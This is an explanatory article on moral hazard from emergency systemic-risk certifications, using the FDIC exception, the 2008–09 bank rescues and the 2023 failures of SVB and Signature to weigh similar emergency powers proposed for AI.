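# Moral Hazard from Emergency Systemic-Risk Certifications, in Banking and in AI

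## What an emergency certification does, and how it can encourage risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of the loss. The idea comes from insurance, where a driver with full theft cover has less reason to lock the car. Moral hazard also arises when nobody has bought insurance but people expect the government to step in.

An emergency certification is a formal finding by named officials that an emergency exists, which allows the government to use powers it otherwise lacks. In a long-standing American example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if large depositors lose money. If the Treasury Secretary finds that the least-cost approach would endanger the economy, the FDIC may spend more. Officials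 used this power in the 2008 to 2009 crisis and again in March 2023, and each time critics objected that people would now expect future rescues.

Members of Congress proposed emergency powers over artificial intelligence in 2026, and the same moral hazard objection may apply to those powers. Whether it does depends on how expecting a rescue changes behaviour, which is easiest to see in banking.

### Why the FDIC must choose the cheapest route

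The FDIC normally insures each depositor up to $250,000 per bank. Any balance above that limit is an uninsured deposit. When a bank fails, the FDIC takes control of it as receiver, outside ordinary bankruptcy. It disposes of the bank's assets and pays its creditors, drawing where necessary on the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks finance through regular charges and the Treasury backs.

Until 1991 the FDIC could weigh cost against other goals, which proved expensive in the 1980s, when more than 2,000 banks and thrifts failed. Regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and in many cases losses grew before the banks closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Andrew Olmem, a banking lawyer and former Republican chief counsel of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in The Banking Law Journal (2023) that Congress objected to the rescue of Continental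 Illinois, a large bank whose depositors the FDIC protected in full in 1984 at a cost of $1 billion. Congress also objected that the FDIC regularly protected uninsured depositors at small and medium-sized banks whose failure threatened nobody else. In Congress's view, both practices gave large depositors less reason to watch their banks, so the banks took more risk and the insurance fund lost more.

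Congress's remedy was the least-cost resolution rule in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. Under the current wording in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the FDIC may act only if necessary to meet its obligation to insured depositors, and only by the method that is "the least costly to the Deposit Insurance Fund of all possible methods". It must compare the options at present value using a realistic discount rate, document its assumptions on matters such as interest rates and asset recoveries, and keep the record for at least five years. It may not increase the fund's losses by directly or indirectly protecting uninsured deposits or other creditors.

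The rule leaves the FDIC three usual options, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The FDIC can pay out the insured deposits and liquidate the assets, transfer only the insured deposits and some of the assets to another bank, or sell some or all of the deposits and assets to a buyer. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes the sale as the most common option, because the FDIC often finds it the cheapest and least disruptive. The buyer may take over the uninsured deposits too, provided the fund loses no more on them than it would have lost in a liquidation, so large depositors sometimes avoid losses without any emergency finding.

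### The systemic risk exception, step by step

Congress allowed one exception to the rule, for failures that endanger the wider financial system. Olmem describes this systemic risk exception as a compromise between ending rescues of large banks and keeping a tool for real crises. Several witnesses had asked for it, including Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

1. The bank is already in receivership. Its supervisor has closed it and the FDIC has taken control. Congress added this condition in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after officials had used the exception to support banks that were still open.
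2. The FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors each vote. At least two-thirds of the members of each board must recommend the exception in writing.
3. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and makes the finding, which the statute calls a determination. It has two parts: that least-cost resolution of this bank "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability", and that action by the FDIC would avoid or mitigate those effects.
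4. The FDIC may then depart from the cheapest method, but only for the purpose of winding up that bank.
5. The Secretary documents the decision and, within three days, sends written notice and an explanation to the banking committees of the Senate and the House.
6. The FDIC recovers any loss to the fund through a special assessment, an extra charge on banks or, if the Treasury Secretary concurs, on their parent companies. In setting it the FDIC must consider who benefited from the intervention.
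7. GAO reviews the decision and reports to Congress on its basis, its purpose and its likely effect on the incentives and conduct of banks and uninsured depositors.

Congress was worried about moral hazard from the start, as the audit requirement in the last item shows. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a housing law that also contains banking provisions, took effect on July 11, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It also requires the failed bank's own regulator to report to Congress on its supervision of the bank, and it broadens GAO's review.

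Most of the hard checks come before the decision and are made by officials rather than legislators. Congress learns of the finding afterwards. The 2010 act is stricter about a general FDIC guarantee of solvent banks' debts, which needs similar approvals from officials and then the approval of Congress. The exception's looser rules allow faster action. In March 2023 the whole process took roughly two days, and a vote of Congress might well have come too late. The Congressional Research Service warns that policymakers with such discretion may have "itchy trigger fingers" and intervene before anyone has proved the need.

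### How protecting depositors changes what shareholders choose

An ordinary insurer can limit moral hazard by charging riskier customers more or making them bear part of each loss. In a bank, people with uninsured money help limit it by studying the bank and, if it looks risky, demanding a higher return or taking their money elsewhere. This pressure from depositors, lenders and investors is called market discipline. Congress capped deposit insurance partly because it expected large depositors to be sophisticated enough to exert this pressure. If people with uninsured money come to expect protection that no law or contract promises them, known as an implicit guarantee, they have less reason to watch the bank.

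A hypothetical bank illustrates the effect. It has 90 of deposits and 10 of shareholders' equity, and it must put the whole 100 into one of two assets. The safe asset always returns 105. The risky asset returns 120 with probability 0.6 and 70 with probability 0.4, which averages 72 + 28 = 100, or 5 less than the safe asset. Interest rates are zero, depositors want to get back 90 on average, and they can see which asset the bank will hold before they agree on terms.

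Suppose first that depositors are certain of protection, so they accept a promise of exactly 90 whatever the bank does. With the safe asset, shareholders keep 105 − 90 = 15. With the risky asset, they keep 120 − 90 = 30 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Shareholders therefore prefer the risky asset, although it destroys value.

Without the protection, depositors in a bank with the risky asset recover only 70 if the asset does badly, so they demand a larger repayment, D, if it does well. They break even when 0.6D + 0.4 × 70 = 90, which gives D of about 103.3. Shareholders are left with about 16.7 in the good state, worth 10 on average. They choose the safe asset, which still yields them 15 because a safe bank can borrow at 90.

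Real depositors are seldom certain either way. Let q be the probability they attach to a rescue that returns their 90 if the bank fails. In the bad state they then expect 90q + 70(1 − q), or 70 + 20q. They break even when

0.6D + 0.4(70 + 20q) = 90, so 0.6D = 62 − 8q.

Shareholders expect 0.6 × 120 − 0.6D = 72 − (62 − 8q) = 10 + 8q from the risky asset. They expect more from it than from the safe asset only if 10 + 8q > 15, or q > 0.625.

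| Depositors' estimate of rescue (q) | Repayment they demand from a risky bank | Shareholders' expected return, risky asset | Shareholders' expected return, safe asset | Shareholders' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103.3 | 10 | 15 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 96.7 | 14 | 15 | Safe |
| 0.625 | 95 | 15 | 15 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 92.7 | 16.4 | 15 | Risky |
| 1 | 90 | 18 | 15 | Risky |

The bank's choice therefore depends on how strongly a rescue is expected and how generous it would be. At q = 0.5 the bank already borrows at a lower rate than its risk warrants, but its choice has not changed. If officials honoured the full repayment the bank had promised, including interest, the tipping point would fall from 0.625 to 0.5.

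Wiping out the shareholders does not remove the hazard. In every row of the table, they lose everything when the risky asset fails and receive nothing from officials. They gain earlier, through cheaper funding, because a certain rescue cuts the repayment they owe if the asset succeeds from 103.3 to 90. So the banks that officials closed in 2023 did not themselves get a bailout, and their shareholders took losses, but this answers only part of the complaint.

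A rescue costs 20, the gap between 70 and 90, and happens with probability 0.4q, so the subsidy averages 8q, which is exactly what shareholders gain. Under the systemic risk exception, surviving banks pay for the rescue afterward through a special assessment. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the law had insured every deposit from the start, all banks would have paid into the fund in advance, including the ones that later failed. In the example, charging an advance premium of 8 to any bank that held the risky asset would bring its shareholders back to 10 and remove the temptation to gamble. A special assessment cannot do that, because it is charged after the bank that gambled has failed.

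Other arrangements can also make shareholders prefer the safe asset while depositors stay fully protected. Suppose 30 of the bank's 90 in borrowing came from bondholders who rank behind depositors and whom nobody will rescue. If the risky asset failed, depositors would take 60 of the 70 and bondholders would get 10. Bondholders would therefore demand about 43.3 in the good state, and shareholders would again expect only 10 from the gamble. The Congressional Research Service applies this logic to 2023, when officials protected depositors but left the failed banks' debtholders exposed. It says that debtholders at other banks arguably still have an incentive to monitor risk as a result. The argument is sound, but it helps little at a bank that borrows mainly from depositors. More equity also works. If shareholders had put in more than 17.5 instead of 10, with deposits making up the rest of the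 100, they would bear enough of the loss to prefer the safe asset even with q at 1.

The example overstates market discipline in one respect, because it assumes that depositors can see the bank's choice and set their terms accordingly. If depositors agreed to 90 because they believed the bank would hold the safe asset, and could neither check nor withdraw, shareholders could switch to the risky asset and collect the expected 18 even with no prospect of a rescue. Market discipline works only if depositors can monitor the bank and withdraw their money, and have a reason to do so.

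### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to believe

The simplest remedy would be for the government to announce that it will never pay, but this would reduce q to zero only if depositors believed it. The government cannot make that promise credible, because a rescue will look better once the crisis comes. This is called the commitment problem.

After the same bank's risky asset has failed, covering its depositors costs 20. Suppose officials fear that if they refuse, frightened customers will withdraw their money from other banks and the economy will lose 50. Paying is then cheaper, even if officials announced the year before that they would not pay. Depositors can work this out in advance, so they discount the announcement and keep lending at 90, and the bank takes the gamble. Had they believed the announcement, the bank would have held the safe asset and would not have failed, so officials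 would never have had to decide whether to pay.

The 1991 law is an attempt to manage this problem with procedure. It forbids rescues by default and allows exceptions only with the consent of two boards and a cabinet officer, who must then answer to Congress and the auditors. That should lower q somewhat. But the people who vote face the same comparison of 20 against 50 as anyone else would. In March 2023 both boards recommended the exception unanimously, so the two-thirds threshold made no difference to the outcome.

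The record since 1991 suggests that uninsured depositors have had good reason to be optimistic. Olmem cites FDIC figures showing that they lost money in 43 percent of bank failures from 1992 to 2007 but in only 6 percent from 2008 to 2022. He concludes that the policy of letting them bear losses has lapsed in practice. By his account, the systemic risk exception is not the main cause. Congress raised the insurance limit to $250,000 in 2008, which made it more expensive for the FDIC to pay off insured deposits and therefore easier to justify helping a buyer take the whole bank as the least-cost option. These frequencies don't measure q for any particular bank, since most failures involve no emergency finding and a depositor cares about the odds at one institution. But they do show that depositors can reasonably expect protection even without a certification.

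Depositors may also think officials would use the exception only for a large bank. Large banks would then have a higher q and pay less for deposits than small ones. This subsidy for size is the long-standing worry about banks that are "too big to fail". The Congressional Research Service observes that few people had put the two banks of 2023 in that class beforehand, so the rescue may have widened the set of banks whose depositors feel safe.

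The government may still be right to rescue some banks. A financial crisis can cost the economy far more than it costs the FDIC to resolve a bank, and depositors may run from a sound bank because they expect others to run. Rescuing that bank prevents damage that no gamble caused. The example leaves some room for such rescues, since the bank's choice doesn't change when q is below 0.625. However, q is hard to design rules around because it depends on what depositors believe, which officials can influence but cannot set. Narrowing officials' discretion might lower q, but it could also slow their response to a crisis they ought to stop.

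### Paying losses, lifting liability and giving orders

The bank exception is only one kind of emergency power. Laws differ in what a certification lets officials do and in how it can encourage risk.

Some emergency certifications let officials spend or promise money to protect people who would otherwise have lost it. The systemic risk exception works this way. It encourages the firm to take risks indirectly, because depositors or lenders who expect this protection stop charging the firm for its risk. The public or the rest of the industry covers the cost.

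**Lifting liability.** Officials excuse a firm from compensating people it has harmed, or limit what it must pay. This affects the firm directly rather than through its lenders. Suppose a company can spend 3 on a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident causing 100 of harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. Under full liability the precaution saves the company 5 on average, so it is worth buying. If the company expects officials to excuse it with probability q, the saving falls to 5(1 − q), and once q passes 0.4 the company does better to skip the precaution. The treasury need not spend anything, because the victims bear the loss.

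**Giving orders.** Officials can order a firm to stop an activity, hand over information or accept outside control. An order by itself doesn't shift losses onto anyone else, and the prospect of one may make a firm more careful, since a shutdown is costly. But managers may take less care if they expect officials to catch a danger in time. A firm that has obeyed an order may also argue later that the government is responsible for the result, which would make the order work somewhat like a grant of immunity.

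A single regime can combine these powers, and the combination affects who has more reason to take risks. Under the systemic risk exception, the FDIC may pay depositors only after it takes control of the bank, and that seizure costs shareholders their stake. Before 2010, officials could pay without seizing the bank. An AI emergency law that only let officials halt a system would not give the developer's lenders a payment to count on, but a clause that shielded the developer from lawsuits over what followed would directly affect how much it spends to prevent accidents.

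## The bank rescues of 2008 and 2009

Officials did not use the systemic risk exception for almost 17 years after Congress created it. Between September 2008 and March 2009, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury announced five emergency actions that depended on it. Falling house prices had left banks with heavy mortgage losses, and lenders could no longer tell which banks were sound. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. Ten days later Washington Mutual failed with about $307 billion in assets, the largest failure in the FDIC's history.

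The Congressional Research Service lists five uses of the exception in this period, as did American Banker in April 2010, but GAO reviewed only three in its report that month. Both boards recommended the exception all five times, but the Treasury Secretary signed a formal determination for only three of the actions, and GAO is required to review an action only after the Secretary signs.

| Announced | Recipient | Help planned under the exception | Treasury determination | Result for the government |
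|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2008 | Wachovia | Loss protection on $312 billion of loans | September 29, 2008 | Never took effect |
| October 14, 2008 | Banks in general | Guarantees of new debt and some large accounts | October 14, 2008 | Fees exceeded losses |
| November 23, 2008 | Citigroup | Loss protection on $306 billion of assets | January 15, 2009 | No payout, and a profit |
| January 16, 2009 | Bank of America | Loss protection on $118 billion of assets | None | $425 million fee |
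| March 23, 2009 | Buyers of troubled bank loans | Guarantees of the buyers' borrowing | None | Stayed a pilot |

### Wachovia

Wachovia was the country's fourth-largest banking organisation and the largest holder of a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed. The failure of Washington Mutual, the second-largest holder, frightened Wachovia's depositors and lenders. On Friday, September 26, depositors withdrew about $5.7 billion, and by evening Wachovia had told its regulator that it could not pay the claims due on Monday. *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the period, describes the weekend that followed.

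Officials could have closed Wachovia's banks under the normal rules. According to GAO, the FDIC expected this to cost its insurance fund nothing, because Wachovia owed enough to foreign depositors and other uninsured creditors for them to absorb the losses. The certification was therefore meant to protect those creditors. Washington Mutual's bondholders had just taken large losses, and officials feared that if Wachovia's bondholders did too, lenders would pull back from other big banks. Officials wanted to know who held Wachovia's debt but could not find out in time.

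Citigroup offered to buy Wachovia's banking operations if the FDIC shared losses on a $312 billion pool of loans. Citigroup would bear the first $42 billion of losses and the FDIC the rest, and the FDIC would receive $12 billion in Citigroup preferred stock and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). The FDIC expected to lose nothing on this deal, but estimated that a rival bid from Wells Fargo would cost its deposit insurance fund $5.6 billion to $7.2 billion. Citigroup's deal would have protected all depositors and the parent company's bondholders, and it offered shareholders $1 a share.

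Within days Wells Fargo returned with a bid of about $7 a share that needed no FDIC money, and Wachovia accepted it, so the FDIC neither paid nor received anything. But the bid followed a Treasury tax notice that made it easier for buyers to write off an acquired bank's losses, so the public may still have borne part of the cost.

Critics can argue that a private buyer was there all along, and officials can answer that their announcement kept Wachovia open on Monday, which gave the better offer time to appear. The evidence doesn't settle this, because Wachovia never failed and nobody knows how much damage its failure would have done. The guarantee never took effect, but for creditors of other banks, the decision to offer it mattered more. The FDIC had already closed nearly a dozen small banks in 2008, but creditors could now conclude that officials would keep a very large one open. The FDIC's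 own history calls the decision an important precedent.

### A guarantee for every bank

The statute refers to the effects of least-cost resolution on "an insured depository institution". On October 14, 2008, the Treasury Secretary applied it to the banking system in general, finding that a bank-by-bank approach would worsen the credit shortage. The FDIC then created the Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program, which guaranteed new unsecured debt issued by banks and their parent companies and insured without limit the non-interest-bearing accounts that mostly belong to businesses and local governments.

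The FDIC enrolled all eligible firms automatically, charged nothing for the first month and then let them leave. It wanted most banks to join so that taking part would not mark a bank as weak. More than 90 percent of banks with over $10 billion in assets stayed in each part of the program. At their peaks, the guarantees covered about $350 billion of debt and $800 billion of accounts, according to Davison's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (2019).

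The Treasury justified the guarantee partly by pointing to foreign competition. Several governments had already announced similar guarantees, and the Treasury feared that investors would move their money to the countries offering the most protection. A government that wants to avoid moral hazard may therefore feel pressure to match the guarantees of a country that is not trying to avoid it.

Banks paid for the debt guarantee in advance, which the earlier example suggests is better than a special assessment afterward. But the basic fee, between 0.5 and 1 percent a year, depended on how long the debt lasted, not on how risky the bank was. Some market observers told GAO that the guarantee had cut the interest on certain debt by more than 1.4 percentage points, so a bank could pay the fee and still save money. The FDIC limited the moral hazard by barring some banks with weak supervisory ratings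 from issuing guaranteed debt.

By the end of 2009 the FDIC had collected $11.0 billion in fees and surcharges and faced claims of $6.6 billion, most of which it expected to recover from the failed banks. All but $2 million of the claims came from the account guarantee, which had brought in only $639 million. Most of the failures were at small banks, so in effect, fees from the large banks that had issued most of the guaranteed debt covered losses on accounts at small ones. The programme as a whole made money, so the FDIC charged no special assessment.

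GAO doubted that the law allowed all of this. The agencies argued that "an" institution could mean several, and that a phrase permitting "other action" freed them from the statute's remaining limits. GAO found some support for their position, but pointed out that this reading would let the FDIC give any kind of aid to any kind of firm once the Treasury judged it necessary, under a law that Congress had passed to restrict aid. The FDIC had also applied one of those remaining limits when it helped Citigroup. No court ruled on the question. Statutory limits reduce moral hazard by making people expect rescue less, but only if people think officials will read the statute narrowly in a crisis.

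### Citigroup

Citigroup had more than $2 trillion in assets and $554 billion in foreign deposits. In October 2008 it received $25 billion from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a fund of up to $700 billion that Congress set up that month. By November 21 it was close to a run. Its managers told regulators that losing 7.2 percent of deposits would use up its spare cash, and in their stress scenario about 2 percent of deposits left each day. The bank was partly to blame. In February its main regulator had criticised management for taking what proved to be "untenable risks for the sake of profitability".

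Late on Sunday, November 23, the government announced that it would share losses on about $306 billion of Citigroup's assets. Officials had concluded that closing its banks by the cheapest method would hurt creditors and foreign depositors, disrupt payments around the world and lead investors to doubt other American banks. Under the final terms, Citigroup would bear the first $39.5 billion of losses and 10 percent of any further losses. The Treasury would pay up to $5 billion of the rest, then the FDIC up to $10 billion, and after that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York would lend against the remaining assets. The Treasury separately invested another $20 billion from TARP.

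Citigroup gave the government about $7 billion in preferred stock for the guarantee. It also accepted limits on executive pay and, for three years, could not pay quarterly dividends above one cent per share without permission. Losses on the assets had reached only $5.3 billion by September 2009, so the government never had to pay. The two sides ended the agreement that December. The government earned more than $12 billion on its whole investment in the bank, according to *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by Neil Barofsky, TARP's special inspector general.

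The profit is a poor measure of moral hazard. Some Citigroup insiders thought the guarantee too expensive for what it covered, and the bank accepted it mainly for its effect on the market's view of Citigroup. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, and Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, confirmed to Barofsky that the main purpose was to show the world that the government would not let Citigroup fail. So the government charged for a guarantee on one pool of assets, but Citigroup's other creditors received an unwritten promise for free, and creditors of similar banks could reasonably expect the same.

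Citigroup also stayed open, with its shareholders still in place. Its share price rose 58 percent on the Monday after the announcement but fell to $1.02 in March 2009. The government later swapped preferred stock for ordinary shares and became the largest shareholder. The existing shareholders had lost heavily, but they could still benefit if the bank recovered. The FDIC's board discussed whether to require changes in management, but the published terms restricted managers' pay without removing them. Fortune's *TARP watchdog warns of hidden costs* (2011) reported Barofsky's warning that propping up banks and keeping their managers would push some bankers towards risks that others would notice too late.

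In the previous section's example, the hypothetical bank's shareholders lost everything if the risky asset failed, and the tipping point for q, the expected chance of rescue, was 0.625. Suppose a rescue now leaves them with a stake worth 5. The risky asset fails with probability 0.4, so the stake adds 0.4 × 5q = 2q to their average return from that asset. The return becomes 10 + 10q, against 15 from the safe asset, and the tipping point falls to q = 0.5. The effect on managers could be larger if they care more about their jobs than their shares.

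### Bank of America and the unfinished loan programme

Bank of America had more time than Citigroup, which received help when it had perhaps days of cash left. In September 2008, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, an investment bank. By mid-December, Merrill's losses were so large that Bank of America considered invoking a contract clause that might have let it renegotiate or withdraw. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve cautioned against this, fearing that the attempt would fail and alarm the markets. The purchase went through on December 31, and Merrill lost $15.5 billion in the final quarter of the year.

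Bank of America was due to announce its results on January 16, 2009, so officials knew when trouble might start and prepared a package in advance. The FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception on January 15. The government would share losses on $118 billion of assets after the bank bore the first $10 billion, and the Treasury would invest $20 billion from TARP. In return for the guarantee, the bank would give the government $4 billion in preferred stock and warrants. The bank's share price had fallen about 70 percent in 2008, but no run had begun, and officials were acting on what they expected to happen after the announcement.

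The parties never agreed on final terms for the guarantee. In May 2009 Bank of America asked to drop it, and in September it paid $425 million to end the matter. The Treasury received $276 million, the FDIC $92 million and the Federal Reserve $57 million. The fee compensated the government for the confidence that investors had drawn from the announcement. Governments rarely charge for an implicit guarantee, and the US government did so here only because it had first drafted an explicit one.

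Other large banks could learn from Bank of America's case that they can receive protection without being near collapse, even after an ill-judged acquisition. But the case is a weaker example of rewarded recklessness than Citigroup's, because officials had discouraged Bank of America from trying to escape the deal. Early help can also unsettle investors. Confidence in Citigroup fell again around the day of the Bank of America announcement, although Citigroup also reported a large loss that day.

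The last of the five actions was the Legacy Loans Program, announced on March 23, 2009. The FDIC would have guaranteed the debt of public-private funds that bought troubled loans from banks, making the loans easier to sell. Both boards recommended the exception, but the Treasury never signed it, and the programme did not get past a pilot. A bank holding bad loans could still have taken the announcement as a sign that it might soon get help selling them.

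### GAO's argument in 2010

GAO thought that announcements like these were a problem because they could calm markets and encourage moral hazard much as a signed determination would, without the Treasury having any legal duty to write down its reasons, consult the President or notify Congress. GAO called them "de facto determinations" and asked Congress to consider requiring the Treasury to explain why it had delayed or refused to make a determination.

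GAO mainly argued that the help worked in the short run but would weaken incentives afterwards. Large depositors with newly unlimited coverage had less reason to watch their banks, which might in turn take more risk. Creditors buying guaranteed debt could ignore differences between banks. The economists GAO interviewed said that ending a guarantee on a fixed date would help, but some thought people might still expect another in the next crisis.

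Large firms stood to gain most from that expectation. The biggest institutions had issued most of the guaranteed debt, and the rescues of open banks had gone to the very largest. If creditors believed that the government would never let such a firm fail, the firm could borrow on good terms whatever its risks. This gave it a reason to grow and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. GAO quoted Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, making much the same argument in March 2009. GAO relied mostly on interviews, official testimony and earlier research. It did not measure any change in how banks behaved, and it presented its conclusion only as a possibility.

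GAO did not propose abolishing the exception. Because creditors might do less to restrain risk-taking, it wanted Congress to make regulators supervise systemically important firms more strictly and require them to hold more capital and easily sold assets. It also wanted a credible way to close large financial companies, including nonbanks, so that shareholders and unsecured creditors lost money and senior managers lost their jobs.

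GAO recorded objections to both remedies. Some economists said that an official list of systemically important firms would show investors which ones the government would save. Making creditors take losses might set off the same panic that had led officials to rescue Wachovia and Citigroup, so GAO accepted that some creditors might still need protection. This is the same commitment problem, because the option to protect some creditors makes a closure safe enough to attempt but also gives creditors a reason to expect protection.

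### The regulators' defence

Bernanke replied to GAO that the agencies had used the power "sparingly and judiciously". They had not used it before the crisis, he wrote, and the Treasury Secretary had signed only three determinations during the worst financial disruption since the Great Depression. He said the actions had kept credit flowing to households and businesses and had stopped the crisis from getting worse. He conceded that they could increase moral hazard and supported GAO's calls for stronger supervision and an orderly way to close large firms. The Treasury also agreed, but insisted it had stayed well within its authority.

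This defence is strongest when applied to the crisis itself. Wachovia and Citigroup kept operating, and interbank lending continued. GAO cautioned, though, that nobody could separate the effect of these guarantees from that of the government's other actions. Bernanke largely accepted the criticism about how banks would behave afterwards, and looked to new rules to address it.

Barofsky and Geithner disagreed about how officials should decide which institutions to rescue. Barofsky found no evidence that the decision on Citigroup was wrong, but thought it had rested as much on "gut instinct and fear of the unknown" as on objective criteria. He wanted regulators to set clear criteria before the next crisis. Geithner, by then Treasury Secretary, told him that nobody could judge what was systemic until they knew the nature of the shock, and that markets and institutions would "migrate around"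 any fixed rule. Either approach could create moral hazard. Banks could learn from published criteria how large or connected they must become to qualify, but without such criteria creditors may assume that size is enough.

### How Congress narrowed the exception

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 limited the exception to banks in receivership, so officials could no longer use it to help open banks. None of the five actions of 2008 and 2009 involved a bank in receivership, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the new rule would have blocked them all. The act also required the largest firms to plan for their own bankruptcy and gave the FDIC a procedure for closing large financial companies.

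The restriction most directly addressed the lesson of Citigroup, that a large bank's owners could keep their stake in an open bank after a rescue. In the example above, it removes the stake worth 5 and moves the tipping point back to 0.625. Even so, Geithner told Barofsky that "we may have to do exceptional things again" after a large enough shock. Congress had also left the protection of creditors largely to officials' judgment. Once a bank was in receivership, officials could still use the exception to protect its uninsured depositors from any loss, so a risky bank could still hope to borrow cheaply.

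## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, March 2023

After 2009, officials did not use the systemic risk exception until March 2023, when they used it over one weekend for two banks much smaller than Wachovia or Citigroup. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was the 16th-largest bank in the country and Signature Bank the 29th. Few people had thought either was too big to fail. State regulators had closed both before the Treasury Secretary signed, so this was also the first use of the exception under the narrower rules of 2010.

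### Two fast-growing banks with large deposits

SVB, based in Santa Clara, California, served young companies in technology and health care. Most of its deposits came from venture-backed businesses, each of which might keep millions of dollars at the bank to pay its staff. Signature, based in New York, lent mainly against apartment buildings and other commercial property until 2018. It then added services for private equity firms and did a good deal of business with the digital assets industry.

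Large deposits funded rapid growth at both banks. According to GAO, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021 and Signature's by 134 percent, while the median for 19 banks of similar size was 33 percent. Between 2018 and 2022, uninsured deposits never fell below 70 percent of total assets at SVB or 63 percent at Signature. The median for the similar banks never rose above 41 percent.

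Uninsured deposits are a fragile way to fund a bank because nervous depositors can usually withdraw at once. SVB had invested heavily in long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities to raise its profits. Rising interest rates then caused at least $4.52 billion of losses on these investments, according to *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026), a Reuters report on a lawsuit over the failure. The judge, Beth Labson Freeman, found that SVB's chief financial officer, its treasurer and others had acted negligently, with encouragement from the board. Bank managers can make mistakes like these without expecting a rescue. The moral hazard objection to the events of 2023 is mainly about what other banks and depositors learned from them.

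Supervisors were slow to act. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco did not downgrade SVB until June 2022, and it was still preparing an enforcement action when the bank failed. The FDIC had repeatedly found weaknesses in Signature's liquidity planning since 2018, but did not substantially downgrade the bank until the day before it failed, according to GAO's preliminary review, *Bank Regulation* (April 2023).

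### From Thursday to Monday

On March 9 SVB tried to raise a large amount of new equity, which set off a panic. The bank held about $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, but the FDIC took over only about $119 billion.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday, March 9 | In the evening, the Federal Reserve warned the FDIC that SVB might fail. Leaders of both agencies and the Treasury began to discuss whether the failure could endanger the financial system. |
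| Friday, March 10 | California's regulator closed SVB at 11:15 a.m. The FDIC moved only the insured deposits to a new bank, and said it would pay uninsured depositors part of their money as early as Monday. By evening it knew that Signature might fail too. |
| Saturday, March 11 | FDIC and Federal Reserve staff started work on recommending the exception. At 8:15 p.m. the FDIC began marketing SVB to buyers. |
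| Sunday, March 12 | At 10:30 a.m. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told CBS News that she was not considering a bailout of the banks' investors and owners. The Federal Reserve Board met at 1:30 p.m. and the FDIC's board at 5:00 p.m. Yellen signed at 5:56 p.m., and the agencies announced the decision at 6:15 p.m. New York's regulator closed Signature the same day. |
| Monday, March 13 | Two temporary banks run by the FDIC opened with all the deposits of SVB and Signature. The Treasury notified Congress. |

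For two days, officials applied the ordinary rule to SVB, and its large depositors expected losses. Signature's depositors had no such period because officials closed the bank and guaranteed its deposits on the same day.

The FDIC listed 24 possible buyers for SVB, but most had less than a day to prepare a bid. It received one valid offer, for the insured deposits only, which failed the least-cost test. Two other offers lacked approval from the bidders' boards and would have failed the test anyway. The Federal Reserve Board voted before the bids were due, without waiting to see whether a private buyer would make the certification unnecessary. After the certification, the FDIC reopened the sale and allowed bids for all the deposits. On March 19, Flagstar Bank agreed to take about $34 billion of Signature's deposits, and a week later First Citizens agreed to take about $56 billion of SVB's.

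Better preparation might have helped. Banks of this size must file resolution plans, which help the FDIC work out how to close them. SVB had filed its first in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it. Staff had so far found that it wasn't thorough and did not list potential buyers for the whole bank. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023. The FDIC had paused its requirement for new plans from late 2018 to January 2021. Officials without a low-cost closure ready are more likely to need the emergency power, and depositors who realise this have more reason to expect a rescue.

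### The six grounds

GAO's January 2025 review sets out the six grounds that staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave for recommending the exception:

1. **Deposit outflows.** If large depositors at SVB and Signature lost money, depositors at other banks might run. On March 10 several banks with large uninsured deposits were already having trouble meeting withdrawals.
2. **Liquidity pressure.** Rapid withdrawals would leave more banks short of cash, and disorderly failures among them could deepen the losses in deposit markets.
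3. **Reduced credit.** Banks that were trying to save cash would lend less, and the funding they found to replace deposits would cost them more.
4. **Disruption to companies.** Many uninsured depositors were businesses that needed the money for wages and suppliers. Some SVB customers had already missed payroll. Several payroll companies also used SVB, so some firms that did not bank there paid their workers late.
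5. **Lost market confidence.** Investors would reassess the risk of similar banks. After SVB failed, an index of regional bank shares had its worst week since 2009.
6. **Wider economic harm.** Together these effects would weaken the economy and raise unemployment.

Most of the harm in the other five grounds follows from the first, because banks would lack cash and cut lending mainly if depositors ran from them. The exception is the harm to companies, since a business that could not reach its money at SVB would have struggled even if no other bank had faced a run. But those businesses needed fast access to cash more than full repayment. Federal Reserve staff considered partial protection. They thought it would help somewhat, but expected material losses for large depositors to do significant damage in financial markets anyway.

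The first ground also explains how a mid-sized bank could qualify. SVB's failure was dangerous because many other banks relied on the same kind of deposits. Treasury staff described the threat as one to financial stability broadly, not just to a few regional banks. This suggests a form of moral hazard that doesn't depend on a bank's size. If many banks take the same risk, each makes it more likely that officials will protect the depositors of the first one to fail.

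Officials collected much of their evidence privately, from supervised banks and confidential reports on withdrawals. Treasury staff also met asset managers and representatives of the venture capital industry, whose portfolio companies had money at SVB, and heard from banks in a similar position. These groups had useful information about the run, but some also stood to gain from a guarantee. Officials had to decide over a weekend, which left little time to separate the information from the lobbying.

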